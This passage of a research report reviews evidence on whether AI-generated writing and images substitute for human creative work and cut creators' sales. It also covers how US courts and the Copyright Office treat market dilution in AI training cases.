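Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested imitation directly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie, in passages of up to 450 words. They gave the same instructions to three language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with 20 sample passages and a description of each author's style. For each of 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on that author's complete works.

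The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of passages, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often they chose the model's passage. The percentages for the fine-tuned models come from the paper, and the others are calculated from its odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
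| Trained writers: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The odds ratios make the preferences look bigger than they were. Trained writers preferred the fine-tuned model's style about three times in four, though the odds ratio of 8.16 could be misread as eight to one. Even so, fine-tuning reversed the result among these writers, who are the hardest readers to please. General readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, so many of them probably had no strong view.

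Fine-tuning a model on one author and generating 100,000 words cost a median of $81, while the writers in the study would have charged $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. The $81 excludes the human labor of turning the raw text into a readable novel, which could be most of the work. The amount of an author's writing available for fine-tuning made little difference within the range tested, so having published only a few books may give an author little protection.

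This is strong evidence that a model can imitate an author, but weaker evidence that its writing is a credible substitute for the author's. The study compared the models' writing with that of other imitators, not with Atwood's or Rushdie's own. The models and the other imitators all worked from a detailed description of what happens in a real passage by the author, so none of them had to invent a plot. No reader paid for anything. But the models date from 2024, and the poor results for prompting may well understate what later models can do.

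In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector over the full text of 14,419 self-published genre novels on Amazon. They classed a book as having substantial AI text if the detector flagged more than a quarter of it. The most successful of these books made $643,000 from 80,431 sales in a year, before Amazon's cut, and each of the top 15 made at least $220,000. Buyers clearly accept some books with substantial AI text, at least when nobody tells them about the AI. However, a person may have written much of the text, and most of these books sold very few copies.

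A writer can also make money this way without producing a substitute for any particular novel. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention press reports of an author called "Coral Hart", who released more than 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and sold roughly 50,000 copies, an average of only about 250 per book.

### Do the substitutes take sales from human creators?

The best evidence of lost sales comes from images. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large stock image marketplace, where businesses and journalists license images for commercial use. In December 2022 the marketplace announced that it would let artists sell AI-generated images, and it began allowing them six months later. For legal reasons, it excluded them from markets for images of brands. Goldberg and Lam could therefore compare markets that allowed AI images with markets that didn't,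 before and after the change, which removes any trend that affected both. The marketplace also labels AI images and charges the same price for every image, so hidden AI use and price changes do little to distort the comparison.

Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives newer estimates from the same project. Total sales rose by 82%, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of artists making them fell by 29%. Taken at face value, a market that would have sold 100 images now sold 182, of which 72 were made without AI, so AI images accounted for more than all of the growth. Because prices were fixed, total income from images made without AI also fell.

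The estimate of market growth has risen from 39% in the 2025 version to 82%. The estimated fall in non-AI sales has changed less, and the earlier regression implies that it was just under a third.

Some of the harm occurred before any AI images were on sale. In the six months after the announcement, production of conventional images fell by about 14% relative to the closed markets. Artists seem to have left because they expected competition from AI images.

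However, Goldberg and Lam sort the images by how artists made them, so an illustrator who switches to AI moves from the non-AI group to the AI group and may earn more than before. Buyers also gained, because they had more variety and, by the researchers' measure, better images to choose from.

Stock images are close to a worst case for human creators because buyers rarely care who made them. Customers who order work from an artist may behave differently. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) used the sudden leak of an image generator as a natural experiment in a market where customers place orders with creators. Average prices fell, but orders and total revenue rose, and established creators kept most of the market. Many of them presumably used the generator themselves.

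There is also little evidence that American artists' earnings fell through 2023, according to *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, which compares artistic occupations with more and less exposure to language models. But these data are early, and an occupation's average earnings can hide heavy losses among some of its workers.

For books, the rise in the number of works is much clearer than any fall in human authors' income. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that new ebook releases on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in early 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They also ran an AI detector on previews of about 48,000 books, and it flagged AI text in more than half of those released in 2025. The flagged books drew far less attention from readers, with an average of 5.9 ratings each,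 compared with 81.9 for the rest.

Reimers and Waldfogel found that the number of human-written books stayed stable, as did their usage, which they estimated from reader ratings. Authors whose careers predated language models released more books after 2023. The researchers also estimate that AI books raised consumer surplus, the value readers get from books beyond what they pay, by about 7% in 2025. This estimate quantifies the public benefit that Weidinger and colleagues mentioned in 2021 and cut in 2022, but it assumes that human authors would have written the same books without competition from AI books.

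However, Reimers and Waldfogel measure releases and ratings rather than income. An author whose books each earn less might write more of them to make up the difference, and they would count her as undisplaced.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues used daily sales data provided by a major publisher to compare books released in 2023 and in 2025, counting pre-orders and the first 90 days of sales. Among books with no detected AI text, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres. This comparison leaves out AI books, so the fall can't come from averaging in thousands of them that nobody bought. Over the whole period, the share of the sample's sales from books with substantial AI text rose from almost zero to about a fifth.

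Their most striking figures deserve less weight. The number of books selling in a quarter grew 19-fold while revenue grew ninefold. However, the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so it starts almost empty, and its catalogue would have grown thirteenfold by early 2026 even if the number of new books each quarter had stayed the same. Older books also keep selling a few copies after their launch, so the number of selling books would tend to grow faster than revenue even without AI.

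The fall in revenue per book is better evidence, but it doesn't establish the cause. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that revenue per human-written book rose by 35% in the one exception, the group covering fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, where AI text appeared latest and in the smallest amounts. That fits their explanation, as does their finding that human-written books hold fewer of the top sales ranks where AI books are more common. But one group in eight is weak evidence against other causes, and demand for romance or crime could have fallen anyway. Revenue per book also rose in 2024, when AI text was already spreading, which dilution alone wouldn't explain.

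The two studies of books can both be right. Reimers and Waldfogel cover everything from travel guides to law books, while one would expect harm to appear first in self-published genre fiction. Its readers read many similar books, and many of them use Kindle Unlimited, a subscription service in which every new title competes for the same borrowing. Human-written books had a smaller advantage in genres where more titles were in Kindle Unlimited.

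### Does copyright leave the gap they described?

The 2021 argument depends on a model's output being able to resemble an author's work without infringing. The evidence mostly supports this. On a scale of shared wording from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned passages scored only 0.16 to 0.23 against the originals. Rare phrases from existing books do make up about 42% of the text in best-selling novels with substantial AI text, compared with 37% in human-written bestsellers. But a simile such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture" is weak grounds for a lawsuit, and the measure doesn't show copying from any particular book.

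Authors have therefore mostly sued over the copying of their books to train the models, whereas the 2021 argument was about what the models produce. Both matter under the American doctrine of fair use, which permits some copying without a licence, because the last of the four factors judges weigh is the effect on the market for the copied work. According to Skadden's *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025), courts typically count only sales lost to works that are the same as the original or substantially similar to it, so sales lost to an original ghost story in Neil Gaiman's style wouldn't count.

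The US Copyright Office proposed counting market dilution as a harm. Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues* dates the proposal to 9 May 2025. The Office argued that a flood of generated works can harm the market for human works of the same kind, even if none is a copy. For example, if thousands of AI-generated romance novels go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model learned from. The Office admitted that this was "uncharted territory". Its argument closely resembles the 2021 report's concern that automated production would cannibalise the market for human work.

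Two federal judges in California disagreed in June 2025 about whether competition from AI-generated books matters under copyright law. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but that building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many rival writers. In his view, copyright law doesn't protect authors from such competition.

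In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria thought the comparison was poor because one person with a model can produce far more than any schoolchild. "Indirect substitution is still substitution," he wrote. Meta still won, and PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains why. Chhabria found the company's use highly transformative, so the 13 authors had to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it. Both developers won on training, but studies of book sales could decide a case under Chhabria's reasoning and would be irrelevant under Alsup's.

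Chhabria also set out what authors would need to show. The hardest part is his last question, how the threat to their sales would differ if developers could not copy their books. A model trained without those 13 authors' books would probably still write passable romance novels. The market studies don't answer this question because they measure the effect of AI books in general.

Chhabria suspected that famous authors had the least to fear and that AI books would mainly crowd out newcomers. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon disagree, because readers in their study liked imitations of very distinctive writers. Chhabria's guess seems better, since those readers judged the text without seeing an author's name, which is much of what a famous author sells.

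Later rulings and settlements have not resolved the disagreement:

- **Bartz.** Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. The money was for pirated copies, not for competition from the model.
- **Kadrey.** The authors asked for permission to appeal in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026).
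- **Thomson Reuters v. Ross.** On 29 September 2026 a federal appeals court, the Third Circuit, rejected a fair use defence by Ross, a legal research startup. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, writing for a group that represents copyright owners, thinks the reasoning threatens AI developers more widely. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes. Mills describes the decision as turning on the market for licences to use training data, which is a different harm from dilution.

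The next big test is the group of cases against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside parties, at least 44 of which discuss market dilution. Creative-industry unions quoted an early OpenAI employee's prediction that better models would make genre novelists more worried about being replaced on Amazon. Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, calls dilution "ordinary competition". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, has no right to keep competing romances off the market. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) makes the same argument under the heading "Competition Is Not Infringement".

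This is correct about outputs, and supporters of dilution don't really dispute it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon accept that a thousand people who read Barbara Cartland and then write romances don't infringe. They reply that AI systems, unlike human readers, make copies, so the law can attach consequences to the copying.

Even if courts fully accepted the dilution argument, much of the harm would still have no legal remedy. A novelist whose books were never in the training data would have no claim, however many readers she lost. People who generate and sell imitations would also be no more liable than before.

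### Which label fits now?

By the 2022 paper's standard, which requires evidence but not proof, credible substitutes for short literary passages and self-published genre fiction have now been observed. A whole novel that readers would accept in place of a particular living author's next one is still only anticipated.

Lost sales have been observed for stock images, though the two papers don't cover image generators. In self-published genre fiction, the loss of market share can fairly be called observed. Human authors' revenue per book has also fallen, probably because of AI. The harm to literary fiction, news and music should still be called anticipated, because none of these studies measures changes in their sales.

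The legal gap predates language models and isn't limited to any one kind of work, so "observed" is the right label for it. It is still unsettled whether developers must pay for the training that makes such imitation cheap.
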